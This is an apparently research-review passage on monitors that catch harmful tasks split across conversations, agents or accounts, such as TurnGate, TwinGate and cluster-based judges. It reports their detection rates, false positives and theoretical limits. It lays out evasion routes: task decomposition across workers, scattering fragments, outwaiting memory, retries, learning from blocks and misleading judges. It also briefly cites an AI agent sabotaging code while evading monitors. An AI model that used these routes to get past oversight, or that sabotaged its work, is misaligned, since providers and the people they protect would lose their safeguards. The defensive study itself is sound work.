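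Shen and colleagues attribute much of TurnGate's advantage to reading the model's answers, but their results for untrained monitors don't clearly support this. GPT-5.2 missed more attacks when it read the answers than the sequential monitor did, which also ran on GPT-5.2 but read only the requests. However, GPT-5.2 with the answers also blocked fewer harmless conversations, so the two are not directly comparable. There is stronger evidence that training on the completing turn helps. The same small model missed 38% of attacks after the first stage of training and 18% after the second, while blocking about the same share of harmless conversations.

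That training transferred only partly to new subjects. TurnGate missed 21% of cybersecurity attacks after training on cybersecurity, but 50% after training only on chemistry. When it was tested on chemistry, training only on cybersecurity instead of on chemistry raised the share of missed attacks from 12% to 41% and the share of harmless conversations blocked from 3% to 26%. A provider would therefore need examples of each kind of harm it wanted to catch early, which is a problem for harms that nobody has studied yet.

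The attacker could also respond to a block by returning to an earlier point in the conversation and trying another route. It succeeded in 26% of cases with one round of five attempts, and in nearly 68% with five rounds. User-level detection could have an advantage here, because a system that judges only the latest conversation would leave out the evidence from an account's 20 earlier blocks.

### Flags inside a time window

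Pramod and colleagues label a "harm window" rather than a single turn. The window opens when an AI agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes when the agent takes the action that achieves the attacker's overall goal. The first flag gets credit only if it falls inside the window.

One of the test transcripts has 72 messages. At message 14, the agent drafts an email designed to trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords. An unsent draft harms no one, so the window opens only at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. It closes at message 68, when the agent sends stolen financial information to the attacker. By message 51, the agent has already collected passwords and logged in to the company's portal, so a flag at message 60 would earn full credit even though much of the harm was done. A provider that wants to prevent that harm needs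 a flag near the start of the window.

The benchmark's decomposition part turns the agent tasks of DecomposedHarm into 1,164 harmful transcripts and 583 harmless ones. Another part tests a different problem, harmful instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, rather than malicious users. The researchers tested three main ways of reading a transcript as it grows, plus a two-model design, and set thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts. The results below use Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, with a separate threshold for each of the last two columns.

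| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, on its own | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, in light of the conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotations that another model has picked out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the best AUC and recall had the worst timing. These figures also make all four designs look slightly better than they are, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. When they fixed a threshold beforehand, as a provider must, the last design's figure fell from 50% to 38% and the second's from 17% to 4%.

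Late flags were not the reason. None of the monitors examined at fixed thresholds flagged more than 3% of harmful transcripts late. The monitor that judged the whole conversation flagged 89% of harmful transcripts before the window opened. Recall counts early and late flags alike, so it can hide late ones, but most flags in this test were early.

Many of the early flags look reasonable. The researchers inspected 21 and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email or searching for someone's login details. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, and one had no good basis. Whether a flag on preparation is too early depends on what the provider does with it. Closing the account of someone who has drafted a suspicious email would be drastic, since the person may run security training for a company. Watching the account more closely would disrupt that person less and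 still leave time to act before the email is sent.

In a further test, the researchers copied 548 harmful transcripts up to the first harmful action and had the agent refuse at that point. The monitor that judged the whole conversation flagged about 95% of these copies. The researchers counted these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. But many of them would be correct for a provider looking for harmful users, because the user had still asked for help with the harmful task.

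### How much the earlier messages help

The benchmark directly measures how much memory improves a monitor. Across nine models, judging the whole conversation gave an AUC 0.033 to 0.089 higher than judging single messages. The gain was smallest for Qwen3.5 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and largest for Mistral Small 3.2.

A small difference in AUC can matter a lot at the threshold a provider uses. On the transcripts without inserted harmless requests, Gemma 4's AUC rose from 0.909 to 0.961, and the share of harmful transcripts it flagged rose from 81% to 98%. But the two monitors differ in more than memory, since the single-message monitor judges the agent's action and the other judges the user's intent. When the single-message monitor is instead compared with one that judges the latest action in light of the conversation, the AUC gain is somewhat smaller, between 0.023 and 0.066.

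Pramod and colleagues treat this as confirming the direction of the earlier result, not as independent evidence, because the harmful requests come from the same collection. The requests also seem poorly disguised, since single messages already gave an AUC of about 0.9, compared with 0.76 for the trained classifier on Brown and colleagues' decomposed questions. When each fragment already looks suspicious, remembering earlier messages does little to improve detection. *HRGuard* (2026), which tests a filter for emotional manipulation in long conversations, gives an extreme example. A running total of suspicion triggered almost exactly as often as judging each turn separately, because the attackers' individual turns already scored well above the threshold.

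The same openness makes early recognition easier. In a check on 50 harmful transcripts, the whole-conversation monitor reached an AUC of 0.885 when given only the first eight messages, which cover about two of the user's typical seven requests. In terms of Wald's test, each request gives the provider a lot of evidence. If an attacker phrases requests more carefully, each one gives less evidence and the provider has to wait longer to decide.

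Inserting harmless requests did not slow the monitors much. In half of the benchmark's harmful transcripts, the researchers gave each gap between harmful requests a 50% chance of containing an unrelated harmless one. This lowered recall by 1 to 5 percentage points on Gemma 4. But harmful requests still outnumbered harmless ones by roughly two to one, whereas they might be a tiny fraction of the requests in a real account.

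The false positive rates are the larger weakness. The benchmark allows the monitor to flag one in ten harmless transcripts, and TurnGate blocked one in six harmless conversations. Raising the threshold doesn't always help, because some harmless transcripts receive the highest possible score. When Pramod and colleagues tried to limit false positives to 2%, five of the six combinations of main monitor design and attack type had no usable threshold. The worked example's rate of 1 in 10,000 is 200 times stricter than that 2% limit, and it counts users rather than conversations.

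### From one conversation to weeks of queries

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single conversations in which most requests serve one goal. The experiments show what a language model can recognise once someone has gathered the relevant requests, but in a months-old account the monitor first has to find them.

The sequential monitors reread everything after each new message, so the amount of text they read grows roughly with the square of the number of messages. For an account with 400 queries of equal length, they would read the equivalent of 80,200 queries instead of 400. To keep costs down, a provider would have to read summaries or a selection, such as the buffer of suspicious queries that Brown and colleagues tested, and might discard fragments needed to recognise the harmful task.

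The closest test of this problem that Pramod and colleagues cite comes from research on AI agents that sabotage their own work. The agent spread a hidden task across several pull requests, which are separate proposals to change a program. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, and only one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it. This suggests that access to a long history isn't enough, though the result may not carry over to people asking questions, because the attacker was a model working on a shared program.

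It is also harder to tell when a task has been completed if the requests are spread over a long period. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the turn that completes the task depends on what the attacker already knows. Someone who spends the weeks between conversations reading textbooks, or asking a different provider's model, may need only the last few answers. A monitor that waits for all the pieces to appear in one account would then flag the user too late or never. These experiments don't vary the time between requests, so they can't show how much evidence survives a gap of several weeks.

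Wrong flags also build up over the same weeks. At the benchmark's 10% limit, a harmless user would collect about 20 in 200 conversations. A provider that closed accounts at the first flag would lose nearly all its regular users, and one that waited for more flags than a harmless user typically collects would give an attacker time to finish.

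## Experiments that link related requests across accounts

Every monitor described so far received an attacker's requests already grouped together. A real provider groups requests by account, and an attacker with money can open many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million of Claude's answers, an average of only about 670 per account, to improve their own models.

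A provider that can't rely on accounts to identify users still has the text of every request. Requests that serve the same task may be similar no matter who sends them, so a monitor could group them by content. Brown and colleagues tested this on hacking tasks in their 2026 paper. TwinGate, a system released a month earlier, doesn't use account information.

### An attack split among many agents

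Brown and colleagues first built the attack they wanted to stop. A supervisor model breaks a hacking task into small jobs and gives each one to a separate worker. Each worker is a copy of a stronger model and receives only its own job, and its transcript looks like routine engineering. An ordinary monitor, which scores one transcript at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack.

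The researchers measured what the attacker gained on ten hard exercises from Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges. The supervisor, OpenAI's free model gpt-oss-120b, solved none of them alone. With ten GPT-5.2 workers, it solved 37% when it disguised the jobs as ordinary engineering and 40% when it didn't. With 20 workers, the rate fell to 20%, perhaps because very small jobs are harder to put back together. A stronger supervisor, GLM-5, solved 90% with or without disguised help. As in the 2025 benchmark, monitoring a strong model can only stop attackers whose own models can't do the task.

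### How the monitor gathers suspicion

The defence processes each new request as it arrives:

1. It scores the request for suspiciousness, as an ordinary monitor would.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists.
3. The monitor compares this vector with the centre of each existing cluster of requests and assigns the request to the nearest. The final version can assign it to several related clusters.
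4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious transcripts, minus duplicates, along with a label for the session each came from.
5. If neither the request nor its cluster has gathered enough suspicion, the request goes through. Otherwise a language model, the judge, reads the cluster's evidence and decides whether to refuse.

The fourth step is the buffer from the 2025 benchmark, now tied to a subject instead of an account. Under its instructions, the judge must treat the same offensive step in several sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition within one session, and must not refuse someone merely for mentioning vulnerabilities or bug bounties. Brown and colleagues deliberately made the policy strict and warn that it can block legitimate defensive work.

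*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) offers some support for showing the judge only a selection of the log. A model that read every session in order lost about half its recall on attacks visible only across sessions, even though the whole log fitted easily in its context. The same model kept most of its recall when it read a buffer of the 50 most suspicious entries. The test had only 54 scenarios in each of its two parts and used models from a single provider, so it is better evidence that long logs make a judge miss attacks than of how much recall a buffer preserves.

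The monitor's success depends on the third step. If three friends each ask one question about a colleague's age, the monitor can combine their questions only if the embedding model places the questions near one another. It might do so for questions that all mention her name, but probably not for questions about school years and office parties.

### Why the monitor compares requests with cluster centres

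If a provider has stored ten million requests in 10,000 clusters, comparing a new request with every cluster centre takes 10,000 comparisons, while comparing it with every stored request takes ten million. The difference grows with traffic. Comparing each of the ten million requests with all the earlier ones as it arrived would have taken about 50 trillion comparisons, while comparing each with up to 10,000 centres would have taken at most 100 billion.

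Brown and colleagues found that the computation needed to assign a request and the memory needed by the monitor both grew in proportion to the number of clusters. Using cluster centres saves resources but loses detail, because each centre summarises everything in its cluster. A fragment that resembles one stored request may therefore not be close to any centre.

The judge is the slowest part, but it runs rarely. About 99% of user traffic had negligible extra delay because those requests only had to be scored and assigned to a cluster. The rest had to wait for the judge to read the evidence.

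### How many attacks it caught

The researchers mixed attacks into simulated data-centre traffic, with either 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as attack conversations. Recall here is the share of attacks that the monitor detected, where a single attack may span many conversations. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

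| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall (attacks) | False positive rate (conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |

Grouping requests across accounts helped at both traffic levels. In the one comparison with equal false positive rates, the improvement was about 11 percentage points. Grouping still missed a third of attacks in the busier traffic. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and a real provider has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every attack.

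At a rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse 14,700 out of a million harmless conversations. At the tested ratio, there would be 10,000 attack conversations alongside that million, so even if the monitor flagged every attack, about 60% of its refusals would be wrong. That share would be higher in real traffic, where attacks are rarer. A user who had 200 harmless conversations would be wrongly refused about three times on average.

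Professional security testers would probably receive far more than their share of these refusals, because the monitor groups requests by subject and looks for steps used in attacks.

### Whether it caught them sooner

Brown and colleagues also measured time to detection in the busier traffic, counted in harmful steps. The 99th percentile was 25.4 steps for the stateful monitor and 37.2 for the ordinary one, a reduction of about a third. The stateful monitor was set to catch 85.0% of attacks, and at that setting it wrongly flagged 4.30% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 68.3% of attacks in this comparison and had to wrongly flag 9.01% of harmless conversations to catch 85.0%.

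At a false positive rate of 4.30%, a million harmless conversations would produce 43,000 refusals, nearly three times as many as at the setting in the table. The best timing result and the lowest false positive rate come from different settings, so a provider could not have both.

The timing figure also describes only the slowest cases. The researchers counted a missed attack as flagged at its last step. When a monitor misses 15% of attacks, the misses probably make up much of the slowest 1%. The drop from 37.2 to 25.4 steps may therefore depend more on which long attacks each monitor missed than on how quickly it flagged the others.

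Brown and colleagues report that their monitor flagged misuse before it reached the most harmful stages. This is closer to what a provider needs to know than the number of steps before detection. A hacking agent may take many small preparatory steps before it does any damage, so a delay of 25 steps could be harmless in one attack but too long to prevent serious damage in another.

### Two months of attempts to beat it

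Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the monitor's scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker could not, and could clear its memory and start again. Their targets were hacking exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve but weaker models generally couldn't.

The testers could sometimes delay the judge's review by scattering one attack over neighbouring clusters. They also found that ambiguous examples stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused wrong flags. Brown and colleagues responded by letting a request belong to several clusters and by removing duplicates from the evidence.

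The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation, and 528 of the 644 (82%) in which they tried to mislead the judge through the text it read. When a judge reads strangers' transcripts together, one person can use the same method to influence its verdict on another.

The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts when the tester switched user IDs, which the researchers had not designed for. It could do this because people who develop a jailbreak tend to try many versions of it. Flags became more frequent as related activity built up across sessions. Within one conversation, their frequency rose over the first few thousand words and then levelled off.

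This is good evidence that linking requests works against attackers who practise on the provider's own system. Six people who make over 100,000 attempts leave many traces, no matter how many IDs they use. An attacker who needs only a few tries leaves far fewer, and Brown and colleagues accept that someone who works very hard to disguise a task can still complete part of it.

### TwinGate and traffic without accounts

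TwinGate makes a harsher assumption, that the provider receives a single stream of anonymous requests in which those from attackers and everyone else are mixed in any order. The monitor has no account numbers, network addresses or conversation boundaries, so it can only compare the text of a new request with the text of earlier ones.

Ordinary similarity is a poor guide here, because the pieces of one harmful task may be about quite different things. TwinGate therefore trains an encoder, a model that turns text into vectors, to place requests by purpose. The training data groups together all the fragments of each harmful task. For each fragment i, training tries to reduce this quantity:

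loss(i) = − average over p of ln( exp(s(i,p)/τ) / sum over j of exp(s(i,j)/τ) )

Here s is the similarity between two vectors, p runs over the other fragments of the same task in the training batch, and j runs over every other request in the batch, including harmless ones. The constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls when the vectors for fragments of one task move closer together and the vectors for other requests move away from them.

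Harmless requests appear only in the sum over j, so training pushes fragments away from them but never pulls them toward one another. The developers chose this because pulling harmless requests together would form tight groups around ordinary subjects such as coding and writing, and those groups could end up near the harmful ones. When they tried pulling harmless requests together as well, performance collapsed.

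They also included each complete harmful request in the training data, so that its fragments would cluster around it, but removed it from the tests. Leaving out the complete requests during training made results substantially worse. So did replacing the trained encoder with a larger one that had no such training, which suggests a weakness in any monitor that relies on general-purpose similarity, as Brown and colleagues' monitor appears to. Their monitor may benefit, though, because agents attacking the same system mention the same files and programs.

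### How a new request inherits earlier decisions

TwinGate keeps a second encoder that it does not train, which measures plain similarity of meaning. It uses the two encoders in turn:

1. If the new request means almost the same as an earlier one, it receives the same decision that the earlier one received.
2. If not, TwinGate looks for the earlier request closest in purpose. If the two are close enough, it blocks the new one.
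3. If neither test finds a match, the request goes through.

Without the first step, the trained encoder could wrongly link popular questions as parts of one attack. For example, thousands of people may send nearly identical requests asking how to reset a router.

The second step relies on training to ensure that only fragments of the same harmful task end up so close together, so the earlier request doesn't need to have looked harmful. TwinGate therefore lets the first fragment of an attack through unless it resembles something already stored. The earliest fragment it could recognise as part of the attack is the second.

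A stricter rule would demand several earlier matches before blocking. The developers compared the options on a test set with one attack per harmful goal, while keeping false positives below 0.2% of harmless requests:

| Earlier matches needed | Recall (attacks) | Average position of the first blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

When one match was enough to trigger a block, the attacker received about 1.65 answers on average before the first block. That is very early compared with the 12-part tasks in the 2025 benchmark, but an average like this leaves out attacks that TwinGate never blocked. Requiring more matches made the monitor block later and miss more attacks, because many attacks had too few recognisable fragments to reach the required number.

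### What TwinGate caught

TwinGate's developers assembled 3.62 million instructions, including fragments of 8,600 harmful goals that several models had divided up. On requests it had not seen in training, TwinGate caught over 76% of attacks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. It did only slightly worse on fragments from a model whose work the developers had excluded from training. A monitor based on the sequential design of Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues caught a similar share of attacks but wrongly blocked more than 10% of requests. The comparison puts the sequential monitor at a disadvantage, because its designers meant it for a single conversation and here it had to process a window of requests from different users.

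An attack counted as caught if TwinGate blocked at least one of its fragments. A live attacker can try another route after a block, so the developers also tested an automated attacker that did this. It succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and 9% with TwinGate. Each failed attempt stayed in memory and made the next fragment easier to recognise. Rewording the fragments raised the attacker's success rate to 16%, and full knowledge of the trained encoder raised it to 18%.

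These results look far better than those of Brown and colleagues, but the false positive rates are not directly comparable because TwinGate's is a share of requests. If a conversation contains five requests and errors are independent, wrongly blocking 0.2% of requests affects about 1% of conversations, close to the 1.47% in the other experiment.

The test data may also make the system look better than it is. Its harmless requests come from collections of instructions, most of which have nothing to do with the attacks. It is harder to distinguish an attacker from an innocent person who wants exactly the same thing. A later study led by Sun, who also led the work on TwinGate, added such people and set a limit on wrongful blocks. Under those conditions, neither TwinGate nor a monitor modelled on that of Brown and colleagues stopped any attacks.

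### How long the memory lasts

Unlike the cluster-based monitor, TwinGate compares each new request with everything it has stored. Fast graphics processors (GPUs) make this possible for a limited number of stored requests. With four GPUs, the system handled over 1,700 requests per second and made 99% of its decisions in under 0.3 seconds. One GPU could search about six million stored requests, but at seven million its memory ran out and the slowest decisions took more than 0.8 seconds.

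At 1,000 requests per second, the rate in this test, a memory of six million requests would fill up in only 100 minutes. An attacker could wait until the first fragment has disappeared before sending the second.

The developers addressed this by merging similar stored requests when memory ran low and discarding those that had not been matched for a long time. They then spaced each attack's fragments as far apart as the test traffic allowed. Detection remained good when the memory could store 25% of all the traffic, weakened at 15% and fell sharply at 10%.

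At 1,000 requests per second, a provider would receive about 605 million requests in a week. Storing a quarter of them would take about 25 GPUs for each of TwinGate's two databases, which a large company could afford. But the provider would also have to keep a searchable record of what people asked, and TwinGate's developers cite privacy as a reason not to keep requests indefinitely.

### Unrelated people who ask about the same subject

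Similar requests often come from people who are only in the same situation, but grouping by content treats the similarity as a sign that they are working together. After a serious software flaw becomes public, security staff at thousands of companies may ask how it works, how to test for it and whether their systems are exposed. Their requests would fall into the same few clusters, and a judge that gives extra weight to repetition across sessions could mistake them for one coordinated attack.

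*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) measured this problem on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The study concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Khilar hid 50 colluding accounts among ordinary ones and gave each a typical number of queries. A monitor then looked for groups of accounts whose query topics differed from normal traffic in the same way.

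The content of requests alone was often enough to link them across accounts. Khilar set aside 17 weeks of traffic until the monitor's design was final. On that traffic, three versions of the monitor caught campaigns that used a standard set of mathematics problems in 86% to 100% of weeks, and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none of these campaigns.

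Request content worked even better as a supplement to other evidence. When Khilar gave the method 30% of a campaign's accounts, which a provider might identify from payment records, it recovered 96% to 100% of all the colluding accounts. The test conditions favored the method, since the monitor knew how many accounts to look for and Khilar set its thresholds with knowledge of the test data.

The same monitor could not distinguish copying from other organised activity. Khilar simulated harmless teams that ran a standard mathematics test on the model from three or ten accounts, as a customer comparing products might. In the early tests, these teams set off the alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as the real campaigns did.

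Ordinary users can also look coordinated without meaning to. Students with the same homework deadline send the same problems, and employees of one company paste in the same template. Khilar notes that Anthropic linked the accounts in one large campaign because they all used one fixed prompt, as accounts sharing a company template would. A campaign has to stand out more than that week's most distinctive harmless group to be noticed. Those groups can become more or less distinctive over time, and one measure of coordination among ordinary users roughly doubled between two periods of the collection.

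Large populations make the problem worse. Colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in most of Khilar's tests, but 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%. When colluders made up 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no monitor that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate.

One mistake could lead TwinGate to block other innocent users. If it wrongly blocks one student's chemistry question, it will also block a classmate who asks almost the same thing.

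## What can be proved when accounts cannot be linked

A monitor that groups requests by content can mistake a class of students for a coordinated attack. A better monitor might make that mistake less often. Sun and colleagues proved limits on how well an ideal monitor can perform when attackers can open accounts that the provider cannot link. They then tested real monitors.

The proof depends on the difference between linkable groups and access coalitions. A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can connect to each other. Sun and colleagues use "access coalition" for a set of requests whose answers reach the same party. An attack succeeds when the requests in one access coalition return every answer the attack needs, no matter how many linkable groups those requests came from.

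### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose three accounts each ask one question about the colleague who keeps her age to herself. The accounts could belong to three friends who pass the answers to the man, or to a recruiter, an old classmate and someone ordering a birthday cake, who have never met. The provider's log would show the same words from the same accounts at the same times in both cases, but only the first is an attack.

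Any monitor receives the same input in both worlds, so it must act the same way in both. (If its rule involves chance, the same random draws give the same decisions.) If it lets all three questions through, the man learns the colleague's age in the first world and nothing bad happens in the second. If it blocks one, it stops an attack in the first world and refuses a harmless person in the second, and no one can tell from the log which happened.

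A better classifier can't tell the two worlds apart, because it uses the same log. Sun and colleagues prove that it doesn't help to add the model's draft answers, its internal activations, summaries of past conversations or a monitor that keeps training on the traffic, since all of these would be the same in both worlds. The provider needs evidence from elsewhere, such as an identity check or a record of what someone did with an answer.

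This argument shows only that the provider can't be certain, because two worlds can produce the same log without being equally likely. If three new accounts ask about the same named woman within an hour, the provider might reasonably suspect that they are working together. To get a numerical limit, Sun and colleagues add a stronger assumption, called exchangeability, that the log contains no evidence of which request for the same piece of help came from the attacker.

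### The cost of stopping a first attempt

In this model, a harmful task needs several operations, which are pieces of functionality the attacker must get from the provider's AI model. The attacker asks for each operation once. Innocent users ask for the same operations for their own reasons, and their requests are "matched" to the attacker's.

The ideal monitor has the full history, unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of which operation each request would supply. It doesn't know who will combine the answers. Any real monitor working from the same log can do no better, so a limit on the ideal monitor applies to all of them. The lowest attack success rate it can achieve is:

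attack success rate = max( 0, 1 − B / D )

B is the average number of matched innocent requests that the provider blocks during one attack campaign. D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. It equals the number of innocent requests for the operation that innocent users request least in each task, added up across tasks. The success rate is for the task the provider protects least well.

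To stop a task, the provider has to block at least one of its operations. If ten innocent requests are indistinguishable from the attacker's, a monitor that blocks the attacker's request half the time also blocks half of the innocent ones, or five on average. The provider blocks the fewest innocent requests by targeting the operation with the fewest innocent requests that look like the attacker's. If that operation has D such requests, stopping every task with probability x means blocking at least x × D innocent requests on average.

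The best possible policy is very crude. The provider tosses one weighted coin per campaign to decide whether to block nothing or to block, for everyone, the operation in each task whose loss would disrupt users least.

Sun and colleagues' main set has 91 tasks with 365 operations. In the balanced case, each operation has one matched innocent request, so D is 91. To reduce attack success to zero, the provider must block 91 of the 365 innocent requests, or about 25%, because the average task has about four operations and the provider needs to block only one of them. If the provider will block only 1% of innocent requests, B is 3.65 and the attack success rate is 1 − 3.65/91, or about 96%.

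The provider blocks fewer innocent requests if one step of a task is unusual. With the 11,393 innocent requests in the full dataset, operations have between 10 and 53 matches each, D is 1,998, and stopping every task means blocking 17.5% of the innocent requests. If nobody else asks for one of a task's operations, the provider can stop that task without blocking any matched innocent request. The limit therefore matters most for harmful tasks made up entirely of operations that other people often request.

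### What happens when people try again

Both attackers and innocent users may try again after a refusal. Suppose that each stops after R attempts, and let β be the share of innocent requests blocked, including repeated ones. The limit becomes:

attack success rate = max( 0, 1 − β / ( d × ( R − (R − 1) × β ) ) )

The term d is D divided by the number of innocent requests before any repeats, which is 91/365 in the balanced case. With one attempt, the formula reduces to the earlier one. If β is 1%, the attack success rate is at least about 96% with one attempt and 99.2% with five.

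To stop an attacker who makes five attempts, the provider has to block all five. It must also block all five attempts by innocent users whose requests look the same, so a fixed number of refusals covers about a fifth as many people as it would if each person made one attempt.

That increase depends on how the provider counts the harm to innocent users. Sun and colleagues show that the limit no longer depends on R if the provider instead counts the share of innocent users who never get an answer, however often they try. If that share is 1%, attack success is about 96% whether people try once or five times. Retries therefore only slightly worsen the provider's already hopeless position when requests are truly indistinguishable, but they matter more when the provider starts with an advantage.

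### When the provider recognises its innocent users

The provider has an advantage if innocent users keep using the same accounts while attackers use new ones. For example, a company's security team might request similar code from the same account every week. The provider could then allow requests from that established account and refuse the same request from a new one.

In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tested, this rule stopped every one-attempt attack but also blocked about 0.8% of matched innocent requests. When every innocent user also arrived through a new account, the same protection blocked 17.5%. The rule resembles an older response to disposable names. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises work by Friedman and Resnick, who found that where people can easily take new pseudonyms, others must distrust newcomers,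 and that this distrust is inefficient.

Retries remove most of the advantage. In the favourable arrangement, a provider that blocks at most 1% of innocent requests can stop every attack if each person tries only once. But attack success rises to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. The provider has to let some attacks through because some innocent users are also newcomers who try again. Refusing every newcomer twice would block about 1.6% of innocent requests, which is over the limit.

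Real traffic probably falls between the two extremes, but nobody has measured where. Sun and colleagues therefore assigned innocent users to accounts at random in 800 ways. With 1% of innocent requests blocked, the median attack success rate for the rule against newcomers was 80% with one attempt and 99% with sixteen. The one-attempt rate ranged from 36% at the 5th percentile to 91% at the 95th, so if a provider's users return through stable accounts, the rule could help a lot in stopping attackers who try only once.

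### Ten policies on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues built their experiment from 500 synthetic programming tasks, each with an unauthorised goal, and ran the programs only in an isolated environment. They used nine for development. Of the other 491, they kept the 262 that met all of these conditions:

1. Two commercial models refused the task when asked directly.
2. The attacker's own model, with its refusals removed, could not complete it alone.
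3. The provider's model answered each harmless-looking part correctly.
4. The combined answers passed a test of the whole task.

The main set consists of the 91 tasks that have at least ten matched innocent requests for every operation. Language models wrote these requests for harmless settings, and each request counted only if its answer passed the same tests as the attacker's. The researchers rotated which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so that no monitor could succeed by recognising a particular wording. They also added ordinary, unrelated requests from public collections.

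The ten policies were eight monitors, a baseline that blocks nothing and a privileged policy that is given the exact operation each request supplies. Each policy could block at most 1% of the matched innocent requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones. The researchers set the monitors' thresholds on separate tasks. The table shows attack success with one attempt, first on tasks similar to those used to develop the monitors and then on new families of tasks.

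| Policy | Attack success, similar tasks | Matched innocent requests blocked | Attack success, unseen families | Matched innocent requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier of word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a free safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters and a judge, after Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
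| Running summary and a judge, after Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge given descriptions of the harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge given neutral notes on each request | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching to known operations | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact knowledge of operations, all accounts pooled | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No policy stopped the attacks while staying within the caps. On similar tasks, the best policy that stayed within them reduced attack success by only 2.4 percentage points. On the unseen families, the running-summary monitor stopped nearly every attack but also blocked almost two thirds of the matched innocent requests.

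Thresholds that transferred badly to new tasks explain part of this failure. But attack success was still 96% at the 1% cap when Sun and colleagues chose thresholds directly on the unseen families. No monitor they could retune stopped every attack without blocking at least 65% of innocent requests. Across 1,381 threshold settings, the median monitor blocked attackers' requests only 1.03 times as often as innocent ones.

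The last row shows that recognising the operations is not enough. The privileged policy kept one record for all accounts and blocked any request that would complete a task. It stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of the matched innocent requests, because it treated strangers as if they were sharing answers. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no innocent requests, but attackers using new accounts always succeeded. A reference policy given the recipient of each answer stopped every attack without blocking anyone else.

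The comparison is a poor test of how well the original monitors work. Four of the monitors used the same small judge model, which read only the first 400 characters of a request. Nearly all the innocent requests began with a long background passage, so the judge almost never reached the question. TwinGate read less than 5% of a typical request. After the researchers corrected this, TwinGate distinguished requests for the protected operations from ordinary traffic with an AUC of 0.78, but still no threshold met both caps and blocked any attack. The proof and the privileged policy are stronger evidence for the limit because they don't depend on how a judge reads requests.

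### Results with retries and feedback

The paper's bleakest result is for the unseen families. Sun and colleagues varied the number of matched innocent requests for each of the attacker's initial requests. When there were about 11.6 innocent requests for each initial request, every policy within the caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed after one attempt and 100% after two.

With only one matched innocent request, two monitors did much better, reducing attack success to 40% and 65% on the first attempt, but attack success rose to 84% and 100% by the fifth. A third monitor reduced first-attempt success to 27%, but only by blocking 17% of the innocent requests. The near-total failure on unseen families therefore depends on many innocent people wanting the same help.

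The researchers also checked that their benchmark could register a successful defence. In an easier test, two of the simpler monitors stayed within the caps and held the attack success rate to 9% and 0% when the attacker had one attempt. The monitors had probably detected a difference in wording between the attacker's original requests and the innocent ones. After one retry, the attack success rate was about 99% against both.

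An attacker can also learn from which requests the provider allows and blocks. In 3,072 simulated settings, an attacker who always behaved in the same way had a median success rate of 47.2% with one attempt per operation. An attacker who had first learned from the provider's decisions reached 99.4%. Full knowledge of the monitor's behaviour would have raised this only to 99.8%.

The provider cannot learn in the same way, because the attacker knows whether a blocked request was part of an attack, but the provider records only that it blocked someone.

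### How realistic the assumptions are

The most important assumption is exchangeability, which Sun and colleagues built into the experiment by rotating the attacker's role. They acknowledge that public data don't show who shares answers, so their results don't estimate how often real attackers blend in this well.

In some real traffic, accounts may be nearly impossible to link. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites a report of a campaign that relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Because an ordinary user wrote the relayed request, its content can be the same as that of ordinary traffic.

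Khilar proves a similar limit for campaigns to copy a model. Suppose harmless groups that behave exactly like such a campaign appear in a share π of weeks, and the provider tolerates false alarms in a share α of weeks. No monitor can detect the campaign with a probability above α/π. If such groups appear in one week in five and false alarms are tolerated in 1% of weeks, the provider can detect the campaign at most 5% of the time.

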